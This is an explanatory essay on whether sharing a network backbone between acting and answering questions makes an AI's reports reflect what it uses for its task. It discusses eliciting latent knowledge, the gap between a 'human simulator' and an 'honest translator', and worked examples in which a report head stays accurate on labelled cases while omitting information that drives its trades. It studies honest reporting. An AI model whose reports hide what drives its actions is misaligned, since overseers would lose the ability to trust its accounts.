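# Does sharing a backbone between acting and reporting make reports reflect task knowledge?

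## The question and the terms it needs

Developers can train one neural network both to carry out a task and to answer questions. They hope that whatever the network learns for the task will also show up in its answers, so that people can ask a capable system what is going on instead of guessing from its behaviour. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, described a simple version of this plan in 2021 in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined an AI that learns a job, like making money for him, while also learning to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired money to his account or what Bob is thinking.

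Training an AI to answer questions requires correct answers, and people can reliably supply those for only some questions. Christiano's plan is to train on those questions alone, in the hope that the AI will answer the others correctly too. He wants the AI to answer questions well by drawing on everything it knows and uses to do its task well. For example, if the AI bought a stock because it expects a merger announcement, he wants it to tell him about the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month, he wants it to tell him about the talks too. That is harder to achieve, since few people who write training answers could know about the talks.

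Christiano laid out the same property as a grid in another post of 2021, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. In a slightly shortened form it looks like this:

| | People can answer quickly | People can answer with careful thought | Careful people err, but a thorough analysis catches it | People never get the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses the information for other tasks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
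| The network answers accurately | yes | yes | yes | ? |

Training can cover every cell but the last, and he asked whether the model would then learn the last one without being trained on it. Nobody can grade the answers in that cell in the cases that matter most, so he proposed similar tests that people can grade. One would train a model that already predicts English and French text to answer English questions about French grammar and definitions, then ask it about the tone of a sentence and have bilingual speakers grade the answers. He worried that this test might be too easy, because honest remarks about French already resemble text in the training data. A test using a model that plays Go and answers questions about the board, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead, might be more convincing.

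"Knows" is a loose word, and Christiano himself put it in quotation marks. Here, task knowledge means information in the network that changes what the network does on the task. This information need not be a set of facts. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) start from the philosophers' distinction between knowing how and knowing what. An agent may be very good at climbing ladders and avoiding snakes, but whether anything inside it encodes that there are five snakes nearby would still be an open question.

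### Backbone, heads and the joint loss

The backbone is the set of layers that several outputs share. It turns an input $x$, such as a camera image or a price history, into an internal state $h = f_\theta(x)$, a long list of numbers that depends on the backbone's weights $\theta$. A head is the part of the network that turns this state into one kind of output. An action head with weights $\phi_{\text{act}}$ produces a trade or a steering command. A report head with weights $\phi_{\text{report}}$ turns the same state and a question into an answer. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) used this layout in a small network that steered along a simulated road while eight more outputs on the same hidden layer described the road.

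Joint training means training the network on both losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{act}}(\theta, \phi_{\text{act}}) + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{report}}(\theta, \phi_{\text{report}})$$

$L_{\text{act}}$ measures how badly the network does the task. $L_{\text{report}}$ measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and in Christiano's setup it covers only questions people can answer. The developers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much the answers count relative to the task.

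Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient gives that direction. Taking the gradient for each group of weights shows which term can change what:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_{\text{act}}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{act}}}{\partial \phi_{\text{act}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_{\text{report}}} = \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{report}}}{\partial \phi_{\text{report}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{act}}}{\partial \theta} + \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{report}}}{\partial \theta}$$

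The task loss changes the action head and the backbone, and the report loss changes the report head and the backbone. Their gradients add up only in the backbone. In a 1994 paper, Caruana traced the benefits of training on several related tasks to this sum.

Because the action and report losses are summed, both train the backbone. The hope is that the report head will learn to read what the task has put there, but the report loss can also add information of its own. If training on the labelled answers adds a fact to the backbone that the action head never uses, the network will answer correctly, but the answer will reveal nothing about how it acts.

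A stop-gradient closes that route. *FineART* (2026), a paper on a two-armed robot, defines it as an operator $\text{sg}$ that returns its input unchanged when the network computes, so that $\text{sg}(h) = h$, but counts as a constant when training takes derivatives. Giving the report head $\text{sg}(h)$ instead of $h$ leaves its current answers the same but removes the term $\lambda \, \partial L_{\text{report}} / \partial \theta$ from the backbone's gradient. The report head can then learn to read the backbone but cannot change it. $\lambda$ also no longer sets a trade-off between the task and the answers, because the two losses no longer train any of the same weights.

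### Ways to connect acting and reporting

Current robot models put two heads on one backbone. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) start with a model already trained on images and text. They add an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that produces continuous motor commands, so that one model can produce both text and movements. Their loss has the form above, a text-prediction term plus a multiplier times an action term. They also use a stop-gradient, but on the opposite side from the one just described, to keep the action expert from disturbing the backbone. They consider this sensible only if the backbone learns about actions some other way, and theirs does, because its text-prediction loss includes actions written as discrete symbols.

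Freezing the backbone stops all updates to it, not just those from one head. When Driess and colleagues froze it and trained only the new weights, performance fell to 0%, because features learned from images and text alone were not enough for controlling a robot. By November 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) listed the stop-gradient among the refinements that apply across model designs. It also describes many models that write out reasoning or predict future observations in addition to acting.

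In another arrangement, the report head reads from a network that its training cannot change. Das and colleagues trained an agent to explore a simulated L-shaped room containing objects drawn from 50 shapes and 10 colours, rewarding it each time it reached an object it had not yet visited. A separate decoder started from the agent's internal state, took in a question such as "How many blue objects are there?", and learned to produce a one-word answer. A stop-gradient prevented the decoder's training from changing the agent, which continued learning to explore. The decoder is a general kind of probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal state. If the agent has not kept the colour of a chair it passed earlier, training the decoder cannot recover it.

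A report head can also be added to a network that is already trained for its task. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. To predict the picture after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. They add a second head, the "reporter", which shares the predictor's computation of what is happening, and fine-tune it on easy cases where people are sure of the answer.

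A language model has no separate heads; the same weights produce a decision or a report, depending on the prompt. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), the model is prompted to choose between two hotels on behalf of Prometheus, given their distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. In a separate context, so that it cannot look back at its choice, it is prompted to rate how heavily each of the five features weighed, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the notation above, $\theta$, $\phi_{\text{act}}$ and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ are now a single set of weights, and every training example can change all of them. Atkinson and colleagues trained only on the choices, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. A separate report head would stay untrained at that setting, but a language model can still answer the report prompt.

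### What a report can be about

Christiano asked the AI to tell him about the world, not to explain its decisions. "A merger announcement is coming" is a report about the world, and it can eventually be checked against the news. "I bought the stock because I expect a merger" is a report about oneself. News of a merger would not confirm it, because the purchase may have followed from an unrelated pattern in trading volume. Christiano and colleagues also ask for reports about the world. Whether the diamond is still in the room is a fact about the room, and asking for it avoids disputes over what the AI is "trying" to do. Reports of the hotel weights, by contrast, are reports about oneself. Evidence about one kind of report does not automatically carry over to the other, since a network could describe a Go board perfectly and still be wrong about why it made its move.

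### Accurate and grounded reports

A report is accurate if it matches the facts or behaviour it describes, regardless of what produced it. It is grounded if the same internal state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. Atkinson and colleagues make this distinction for reports about oneself, but they call accuracy "faithfulness" and use "introspection" only for reports that have both properties. For grounding, Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) requires that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. His example of a failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its training included that description, not because it inspected its own architecture. Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires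 a causal connection between the internal state and the content of the report.

Suppose a bank trains a language model to approve or refuse loans, and also trains it on the staff handbook, which states that income counts most. When a clerk asks what counts most in its decisions, the model outputs "income". This answer is accurate, but it comes from the handbook. If the bank then retrains the model on loan files in which debt decides the outcome, the decisions will change, but the answer may well stay the same.

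The natural test is therefore to change the internal state and watch the report, but the change may reach the report by a path that bypasses the state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this problem "causal bypassing" in *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). For example, if the new loan files include officers' notes reading "refused, too much debt", retraining on them shifts the decisions and separately teaches the model a sentence about debt. The report then changes along with the decisions without depending on them.

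People also give accurate but ungrounded reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people mostly explain their own judgments using general theories of cause and effect. They attributed correct reports to "incidentally correct employment" of those theories, which happens when the real cause is also noticeable and plausible.

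The plan was meant for questions that nobody can check, where the source of an answer is most of the evidence available for judging it. If someone can check the answer, accuracy may be enough, whatever the source. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored facts about oneself may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply them for every case, while a report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate.

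Grounding does not guarantee truth either. If the network wrongly predicts a merger, buys the stock because of that prediction, and reports the merger, the report is grounded but false. It still gives the AI's own view of the world, which is what Christiano asked for.

### What the hope requires

For the plan to work, four conditions have to hold together.

1. Shared features. The features that the action relies on must also be available to the report. A common backbone permits this without forcing it, since, as Caruana noted, some hidden units can specialise in one task while the other outputs keep their connections to them small.

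2. Readable knowledge. The information must be in a form that a report head can turn into an answer. An expectation of a merger could be spread across the network in a way that moves the trade and that no head of reasonable size can put into words.

3. A training signal that rewards telling it. The labels cover only what people can check, and on those questions an honest translator, which puts the network's own knowledge into words, may score no better than a human simulator, which predicts what a human judge would say.

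4. A common cause. The state that produces the action must also produce the report, at the time the network acts or answers. Common training data are not enough. A network could trade on one estimate of the merger's chances and answer from another that it absorbed from news articles, and the two would agree until the articles were wrong.

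## When jointly trained heads share features

How closely two tasks are related affects whether their heads on a shared backbone use the same features, but so do details that have nothing to do with honesty, such as layer width.

### Caruana's evidence for sharing

In 1997, Caruana compared his steering network, which also output eight descriptions of the road, with networks trained only to steer. Adding the descriptions cut the steering error by 15.9% relative to the best steering-only network and by 27.7% relative to the average one. He attributes the gain partly to lane markings, which the steering-only networks often ignored because the markings take up little of the image, change in appearance and are sometimes missing. A network that also has to output the position of the centre line must learn features for it, and the steering output can then use those features.

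The gain depended on the content of the extra labels. When Caruana shuffled them among the training examples, so that each image had the description of another road, the network did only about as well as one trained on steering alone.

Christiano's plan depends on the reverse effect, in which learning to act improves the descriptions. In Caruana's experiment, five of the eight descriptions also became significantly more accurate than in the best single-output networks, and the error on the brightness of the road surface fell by 29.6%. The other three barely changed. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that steering helped. All nine outputs were trained together, so the gains may have come entirely from training on the other descriptions.

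The plan depends on a mechanism that Caruana calls "eavesdropping". If a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another, a network trained only on the second task may never learn it. Training on both tasks lets the network learn the feature from the first and use it for the second. In the merger example, the trading loss would produce a feature that detects secret talks, because detecting them makes money. The report head would learn to use that feature, but only if doing so improves its answer to some labelled question.

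Caruana also measured how much outputs share a hidden layer. He trained one network on 120 small functions of variables drawn from a set of six, such as "if A is above 1/2, output B, otherwise output C", and measured how sensitive each output was to each of the 64 hidden units. Functions with more variables in common relied more on the same units, although he gave the network no information about which functions were related. For functions with no variables in common, the sensitivities were slightly negatively correlated, so these functions tended to use different units.

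Sharing can fail even when a good shared solution exists. In another experiment, Caruana built two tasks, each with one solution that worked for both tasks and one private solution. Training on the first task was strongly biased towards its private solution. Training on the second task alone was equally likely to reach either solution, but joint training usually led to its private solution, because training on the first task had moved the hidden layer away from the shared one.

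### How width can force sharing

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has $k$ tasks. For task $i$, the matrix $X_i$ holds the inputs, one example per row, and $y_i$ holds the correct outputs. All tasks share a matrix $B$, which turns each input into $r$ hidden values, and each task has its own list of $r$ output weights, $A_i$. Training minimises the total squared error:

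$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert y_i - X_i B A_i \rVert^2$$

Here $B$ is the backbone, each $A_i$ is a head, and $r$ is the width of the backbone. The product $BA_i$ is the linear function that the network computes for task $i$. Let $\theta_i$ be the function that fits task $i$ best when it is the only task.

Wu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that if $r \geq k$, there is an optimum at which $BA_i = \theta_i$ for every task. They put $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ into separate columns of $B$ and have each head read only its own column. Every task then has its lowest possible error and the same function it would have if trained alone. They call this "no transfer" and conclude that a shared layer has to be narrow to force transfer between tasks. With one action and one report, two hidden values are enough to keep them separate.

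Suppose a trading network receives two numbers: $x_1$, a public signal about a company, and $x_2$, a measure of signs of secret merger talks. The right estimate of the coming price rise is $3x_1 + x_2$, and the action head learns to trade on it from cases with and without secret talks. The report should state the same estimate, but people can label reports only for cases without secret talks. Every labelled case therefore has $x_2 = 0$, and its label is $3x_1$.

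At width 1, the backbone computes a single value $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, which the action head multiplies by a number $a$. Fitting the trades requires $ab_1 = 3$ and $ab_2 = 1$. The report head multiplies the same $h$ by a number $c$, and fitting the labels requires $cb_1 = 3$. So $c = a$, and the report must be $3x_1 + x_2$ everywhere, including cases nobody could label.

At width 2, the backbone can pass on both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The action head weighs them 3 and 1. The report head weighs them 3 and $t$, which gives the report $3x_1 + t x_2$. Since $x_2 = 0$ in every labelled case, all values of $t$ have zero loss:

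| | Labelled case, $x = (1, 0)$ | Unlabelled case, $x = (1, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the action uses | 3 | 5 |
| Report with $t = 1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Report with $t = 0$ | 3 | 3 |
| Report with $t = -1$ | 3 | 1 |

With $t = 0$, the network trades on an estimate of 5 and reports 3. The backbone encodes the signs of secret talks, and they affect the trade, but the report head gives them no weight. More training on the same labelled cases would not correct this, because the report is already perfect on all of them.

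Wu and colleagues looked for the effect of width in a real network, an LSTM (which reads text word by word) trained on six text-classification tasks. The shared network did best at width 100, whereas the best widths for six separate networks totaled 1,205. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 96.0% on one set of movie reviews and from 82.3% to 90.8% on another. Both sets draw on the same collection of reviews, so overlapping data may explain some of the gain. Accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

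Caruana's multi-output networks beat single-output networks even when they were larger than all the single-output networks combined. On a task of ranking pneumonia patients by risk, about 32 hidden units were best for a single output, while the network with extra outputs did somewhat better with as many as 512. The outputs must therefore have shared features for some reason other than a shortage of units.

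### What training picks when sharing is optional

Proposition 1 proves that a solution without transfer exists, but not that training finds it rather than another solution with the same loss. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, often influences which solution training finds. It favours the one with the smallest weights among those that fit the data.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out what this preference amounts to in a "diagonal" linear network, where each hidden unit reads only one input. Let $\beta_d^{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_d^{\text{report}}$ be the coefficients of input $d$ in the two outputs. Among the solutions that fit the data, the one with the smallest weights also minimises

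$$2 \sum_d \sqrt{(\beta_d^{\text{act}})^2 + (\beta_d^{\text{report}})^2}$$

Because of the square root, reusing an input adds less to the total than using a new one. If the action already uses an input with coefficient 3, giving the report the same coefficient on that input raises its term from 3 to about 4.2. Using a new input with coefficient 3 would add 3. So the network tends to reuse features even when it has unused units.

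In the trading example, the coefficients are $(3, 1)$ for the action and $(3, t)$ for the report, so the penalty is $2(\sqrt{18} + \sqrt{1 + t^2})$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. Using $x_2$ in the report adds less to the penalty than it would if the action did not already use $x_2$, but it still adds something, and no labelled case requires it. A bias towards reusing features therefore selects the report that leaves out the secret talks.

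A fully connected network, where each hidden unit can read any mixture of inputs, gives the opposite answer. For a linear network of this kind with weight decay on both layers, the penalty is twice the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the two outputs' coefficients. For the trading example that works out to

$$2\sqrt{19 + t^2 + 6\,|t - 1|}$$

The sum of squared weights is smallest at $t = 1$, where it is about 8.9, compared with 10 at $t = 0$. At $t = 1$ the action and the report are the same function, so one hidden unit that computes $3x_1 + x_2$ can serve both. At $t = 0$ they are different functions and the network needs two units. The diagonal network cannot build the combined feature, so it cannot reduce its weights by sharing it. Both networks have the same data and the same bias toward small weights, but only the network that can share the feature reports accurately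 on the unlabelled cases.

Nonlinear networks can also share features without being narrow. In *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021) define a model as unable to benefit from joint training if removing the other tasks' data never changes what it learns on a given task. They prove that ReLU networks, whose units output zero for any negative input, can benefit under weight decay even as their width goes to infinity. Sharing requires training to change the features, because the outputs are completely independent in other well-known mathematical descriptions of infinitely wide networks, which treat the features as fixed.

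These results describe the solution with the smallest weights, which ordinary training may not reach. Lippl and Lindsey use it to approximate what gradient descent finds when it starts from small weights. They also found that joint training in small ReLU networks used separate units for features that were similar but not identical, which limits reuse. When the two tasks' features had a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means the same direction), joint training beat single-task training only when data were scarce. Training on one task and then fine-tuning on the other made better use of the similarity.

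That could matter for reports, because a human concept may match the network's feature only roughly. The trading network might respond to a mixture of unusual option prices and executives' travel, while the labelled questions are about "merger talks". Training on the joint loss could then produce a second, similar feature for answering the question, instead of connecting the report head to the feature that drives the trade.

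The number of questions a report head is trained on may also matter. Training a network on one task favours solutions that use few hidden features. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows mathematically that with a large number of interchangeable tasks, the penalty falls on the squared weights, which removes the pressure to use only a few features. A report head trained on thousands of kinds of question might therefore use more of the backbone than one trained on a single question, although real questions are hardly interchangeable.

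### When the two outputs need different functions

A narrow backbone guarantees an accurate report in the trading example only because the action and the report need the same function. Suppose the question is instead about something whose correct answer is $x_1 - 3x_2$. This time people can label every case, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero by the same amount. The two functions, $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - 3x_2$, are then uncorrelated, so a single hidden value that carries one holds no information about the other.

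Under Wu and colleagues' Proposition 3, when all tasks have the same inputs, a narrow layer keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the correct outputs, after weighting each task by its importance in the loss. Here both outputs vary equally, so what the layer keeps depends on the weight $\lambda$ on the report loss. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the layer keeps $3x_1 + x_2$, and the report head can do no better than always answering zero. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the report is perfect and the trading fails. People want to ask a capable system about many things, so a backbone narrow enough to force sharing would ruin most of the answers.

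Even when two tasks need similar functions, training them together can hurt. Wu and colleagues simulated pairs of tasks whose correct functions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, and trained them through a single shared hidden value. The second task helped the first when the inputs of both varied mostly along the same directions, but hurt it when they varied along different directions, unless the second task had many examples. This kind of mismatch is likely between reporting and acting, because the cases people can label may well differ from those the system meets in its work.

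Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a more general limit, which applies to any backbone and does not depend on how it was trained:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} I(Z_s; Y^{(i)}) \leq C_s + TC(Y^{(1:T)})$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $Z_s$ is the backbone's internal state, and $Y^{(i)}$ is the correct output for task $i$. The mutual information $I(Z_s; Y^{(i)})$ measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about that output. The left side sums this over all tasks. $C_s$ is the backbone's capacity, an upper limit on how much information its state can hold about the input.

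The last term is the total correlation of the correct outputs, which measures their redundancy:

$$TC(Y^{(1:T)}) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} H(Y^{(i)}) - H(Y^{(1:T)})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first part adds up the uncertainty about each output separately, and the second is the uncertainty about all of them together. If the outputs are unrelated, the two are equal and the redundancy is zero.

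Suppose a buy-or-hold decision and a yes-or-no question each have two equally likely answers, so each holds one bit. The backbone's capacity is also one bit. If the right decision always goes with the same answer, the redundancy is one bit, and the inequality allows the backbone's information about the decision and its information about the answer to add up to two bits. One bit in the backbone can then determine both. If the decision and the answer are unrelated, the redundancy is zero and the total cannot exceed one bit, so the backbone can determine one of them fully or carry partial information about each.

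Khan also gives the exact version:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} I(Z_s; Y^{(i)}) = I(Z_s; Y^{(1:T)}) + TC(Y^{(1:T)}) - \Delta$$

The first term on the right is the information the state holds about all the outputs together. $\Delta$ is the redundancy that remains among the outputs once the state is known. If the buy decision and the answer always match but the state holds no information about either, $\Delta$ is one bit and the whole sum is zero. If the state determines both, $\Delta$ is zero.

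Unrelated tasks therefore need capacity in proportion to their number. Keeping at least $b$ bits about each of $T$ unrelated outputs requires a capacity of at least $Tb$. If the outputs have redundancy of at most $\tau$, this minimum falls to $Tb - \tau$.

The inequality limits what information the backbone can contain, but a head may still fail to use that information. At width 2 in the trading example, the state holds both inputs in full for any value of $t$, so the mutual information is the same whether the report is accurate or leaves out the secret talks. Extra capacity keeps tasks from competing for space in the backbone, but it cannot ensure that the report head uses the relevant information.

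Khan tested the trade-off on BERT, a language model from 2018, by freezing its weights and training adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The tasks were to detect twelve emotions in short texts. One version used a single adapter for all twelve, and another grouped similar emotions and gave each group its own adapter, with the same total rank (a measure of the adapters' size). At rank 8, the single adapter scored 0.708 and the grouped ones 0.821, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a more varied set of eight language tasks, the scores were much closer, at 0.712 and 0.723 respectively.

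A shortage of capacity explains only part of this. On the emotion tasks, the single adapter scored 0.744 at rank 4 but 0.682 at rank 32. If capacity were the main problem, the larger adapter should have done better. Conflicts between the tasks' gradients, or unstable training, seem more likely to explain the decline.

Developers of large robot models also face this kind of interference. Driess and colleagues use a stop-gradient on the action side, which protects existing features but removes one way for the two outputs to shape shared features.

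### Networks that split in two

The clearest example of two tasks separating inside one network is from vision research. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognise faces, another to recognise objects, and a third to do both. The face network's features were poor for telling objects apart, and vice versa. The third network did nearly as well at both tasks as the networks trained on only one. It could have done so by using the same features for both tasks, or by using separate parts of the network for each.

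To find out, Dobs and colleagues went through each layer of the third network and removed the 20% of filters (units that detect a particular visual pattern) that contributed most to recognising faces. They measured how much performance fell on faces and on objects, then repeated the test with the filters that contributed most to recognising objects. If both tasks relied on the same filters, removing them would hurt both about equally. If each task had its own, removing one task's filters would mainly hurt that task.

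The researchers combined these differences into an index of segregation. According to Medical Xpress' *The spontaneous emergence of brain-like functional specialization in neural networks* (2022), the index was small in the first layers and grew through the middle of the network, reaching a maximum of 0.75. The early layers served both tasks, while layers closer to the outputs increasingly served one or the other, even though nothing in the architecture encouraged this split.

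The split was weaker for some other pairs of tasks. Dobs and colleagues trained one network on food and objects and another on cars and objects, and found segregation in both. In the published figures, cars separated from objects later and less strongly than faces or food did. In the abstract of a talk, Dobs describes both food and cars as less segregated than faces.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that lesion tests of this kind, which remove one part at a time, may not be enough to establish causation, even when two lesions have opposite effects. The index is good evidence that the two tasks relied on different filters to different degrees, but weaker evidence for two independent systems that exchange no information.

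Faces and objects are also poorly suited to sharing features, because the details that distinguish two people are of little use for telling a chair from a dog. An action and a report usually concern the same situation, which is closer to the case studied in *Challenging the Classical View*. *Challenging the Classical View* examined networks trained to recognise either a person's identity or their facial expression. Networks trained only on expression also learned to represent identity, and those trained only on identity learned to represent expression. The paper presents this as a proof of principle, not a guarantee that every architecture would behave the same way.

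With more tasks, sharing and specialisation can occur in the same network, as they did in Caruana's network with 120 outputs. *A tale of two lexica* cites work by Yang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. It describes their results on 20 cognitive tasks as similar to those for faces and objects.

### Acting and predicting reward

Reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, offers a closer parallel to acting and reporting. Many such systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward will follow, which is a simple report about the world. The actor and critic often share a backbone.

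Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this arrangement with one that gives the actor and the critic separate backbones. They used Procgen, a set of video games with many different levels, and estimated how much information the features held about several things. The table gives the change relative to a shared backbone:

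| Information held in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments directly follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor held more information about future reward than the shared backbone did, even though it was no longer trained to predict reward. A head that reported expected reward might therefore get plenty of information from a network trained only to act. But the actor lost nearly all information about which moments follow each other, so a decoder like the one Das and colleagues used could not recover it to answer a question about what happens next.

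Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent needs only two internal states to act perfectly, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs the number of parts still to come, because that number affects how much reward remains, even though it doesn't affect the current decision.

They argue from examples like this that one shared backbone will generally not be optimal for both heads. They call a backbone optimal only if it allows the lowest possible loss and uses as few distinct states as possible. A larger shared backbone could hold everything both heads need and still support perfect outputs, and it would fail this definition only because it holds more than either head needs alone.

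The extra information can still do harm. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse an agent does on new levels than on its training levels. The bound grows with the amount of information the actor's features hold about which training level the agent is in. For example, an actor might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. This rule works during training but fails on new levels. Since a separate critic holds more of this information and a separate actor less, a shared backbone may give the actor details that lead it to learn such rules.

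Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the actor benefits from what the critic learns. Garcin and colleagues cite two papers in which training information about future reward into the actor's features made agents learn faster and cope better with new levels, and two in which agents with a shared backbone coped better with new levels when their predictions of reward were worse. The first pair includes work on phasic policy gradient, which alternates between two training phases. In the version with a shared backbone, a stop-gradient keeps the critic's loss from changing the backbone while the actor is learning. The loss reaches the backbone only in the other phase, which also penalises changes to the actor's choices, so the backbone can take in information about reward without much change in behaviour.

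An actor and a critic with separate backbones still influence each other. Training compares the reward the actor received with the reward the critic predicted, so the critic's errors affect which actions the actor learns to prefer. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's influence tends to push the actor towards behaviour that makes the critic's learning easier, which changes the data both learn from. Some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but could prevent the actor from reaching the best policy.

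## What a report head can read from a frozen network

A report head that can't change the backbone can read only what the backbone learned from training on something other than reporting. Das and colleagues used their question decoder this way to measure how much an exploring agent had learned about its room. The decoder's training didn't change the agent, but the agent wasn't fully frozen because it kept learning from its own training.

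### Answers from an exploring agent

At each step, the agent receives a small first-person image $x_t$. An LSTM combines this image with information kept from earlier steps to form an internal state $h_t$, which the agent uses to choose its next action. The rewards reset whenever the agent has collected the reward for every object, and the episode ends after 30 seconds.

This reward gives the agent a reason to find objects and remember where it has been, but no obvious reason to remember that the chair was red. Das and colleagues therefore compared an agent trained on reward alone with two agents that also had to predict what they would see. Both predictive agents have a "simulation network" that starts from $h_t$, takes in the actions the agent goes on to perform, and produces a simulated state for a moment up to 16 steps ahead. The two differ in how training uses the simulated state:

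- In CPC|A, a classifier gets the simulated state together with an encoded image. It must tell whether the agent really saw that image at that moment or whether the image comes from another episode.
- In SimCore, a generative model must predict the image itself, pixel by pixel. Training raises the probability $p(x_{t+k} \mid h_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k})$ of the image that appears $k$ steps later, given the state and the actions $a$.

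The decoder is another LSTM, which receives the question at each of 12 computation steps. The researchers scored its answers at the end of the episode, when the object the question was about might be out of view.

Two other agents provide reference points for the scores. The first received blank images, so its score shows how well a decoder can do by guessing common answers. The second had no stop-gradient, so training on the questions also updated its backbone, as in Christiano's plan. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for six of the nine question types.

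| Question | Blank images | Reward only | CPC\|A | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |
| What shape is the green object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
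| Are there as many red objects as blue ones? | 49 | 53 | 50 | 56 | 51 |

The reward-only agent was good at its task and reached every object in the room more than once, so it had seen enough to answer every question. Yet it clearly beat the agent with blank images only on counting, perhaps because a rough idea of how full the room is helps with both exploring and guessing the count. A larger decoder made no difference. Giving the decoder more computing steps, up to 12, improved the answers it got from SimCore's state, but no decoder of any size could recover an object's shape from the reward-only agent.

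Prediction alone was not enough either. None of the CPC|A variants answered better than chance, although both predictive agents collected more reward than the plain one and CPC|A's state allowed a better reconstruction of the room's layout from above. A likely reason, which the experiments do not test, is that CPC|A can tell the true image from one of another room by a single detail, while predicting every pixel requires the shape and colour of everything in view. If so, the questions a network can answer after training depend on which details the loss penalised it for getting wrong.

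This is a difficulty for Christiano's plan, which relies on the system learning the relevant knowledge from its task. Here the agent learned almost none of that knowledge from the task and most of it from an added prediction loss. A trading system would presumably learn more about mergers than this agent learned about chairs, since mergers affect its profits, but it might learn only what its trades require.

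SimCore's overall score came close to that of the agent trained on the questions, and SimCore did better on "Is there a cushion?" Das and colleagues suggest that the question losses and the exploration reward may have interfered with each other. On some questions, though, the gap was large. Training on the questions raised accuracy on shapes from 72% to 96%, so much of what the jointly trained network could report could not be read from a network trained to predict images.

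The researchers also tested the decoder on combinations of shape and colour that they had left out of its training. It might be trained on blue cars and green tables, for example, but never on a blue table. It did somewhat worse on the left-out combinations than on the others but far better than chance, which suggests that it could read shape and colour separately. This is a mild version of what Christiano wants, which is correct answers where nobody supplied labels, but people can still check the answers to all these questions. The ranking of the agents also held in a second simulated environment, with 20 kinds of object and no retuning.

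### Networks that bet on another network

A head can also report on the network it reads, for example on whether that network's answer is right. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built pairs of networks in which the first does a task. The second, "second-order" network reads from the first and places a high or low bet on whether the first is correct. The pairs modelled experiments in which people bet on their own decisions, a method psychologists had proposed for measuring whether people are aware of what they know.

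In one simulation, a network chose among four decks of cards with different payoffs, while a second network, the report head, read its hidden units and bet on its choices. Both learned at the same time, but the researchers could change the report head's learning speed without affecting the first network. Good betting lagged well behind good choices when the report head learned slowly, as it does in people, but followed them closely when it learned fast. A faster report head could already use the same hidden units, so the lag came from the report head's slow learning.

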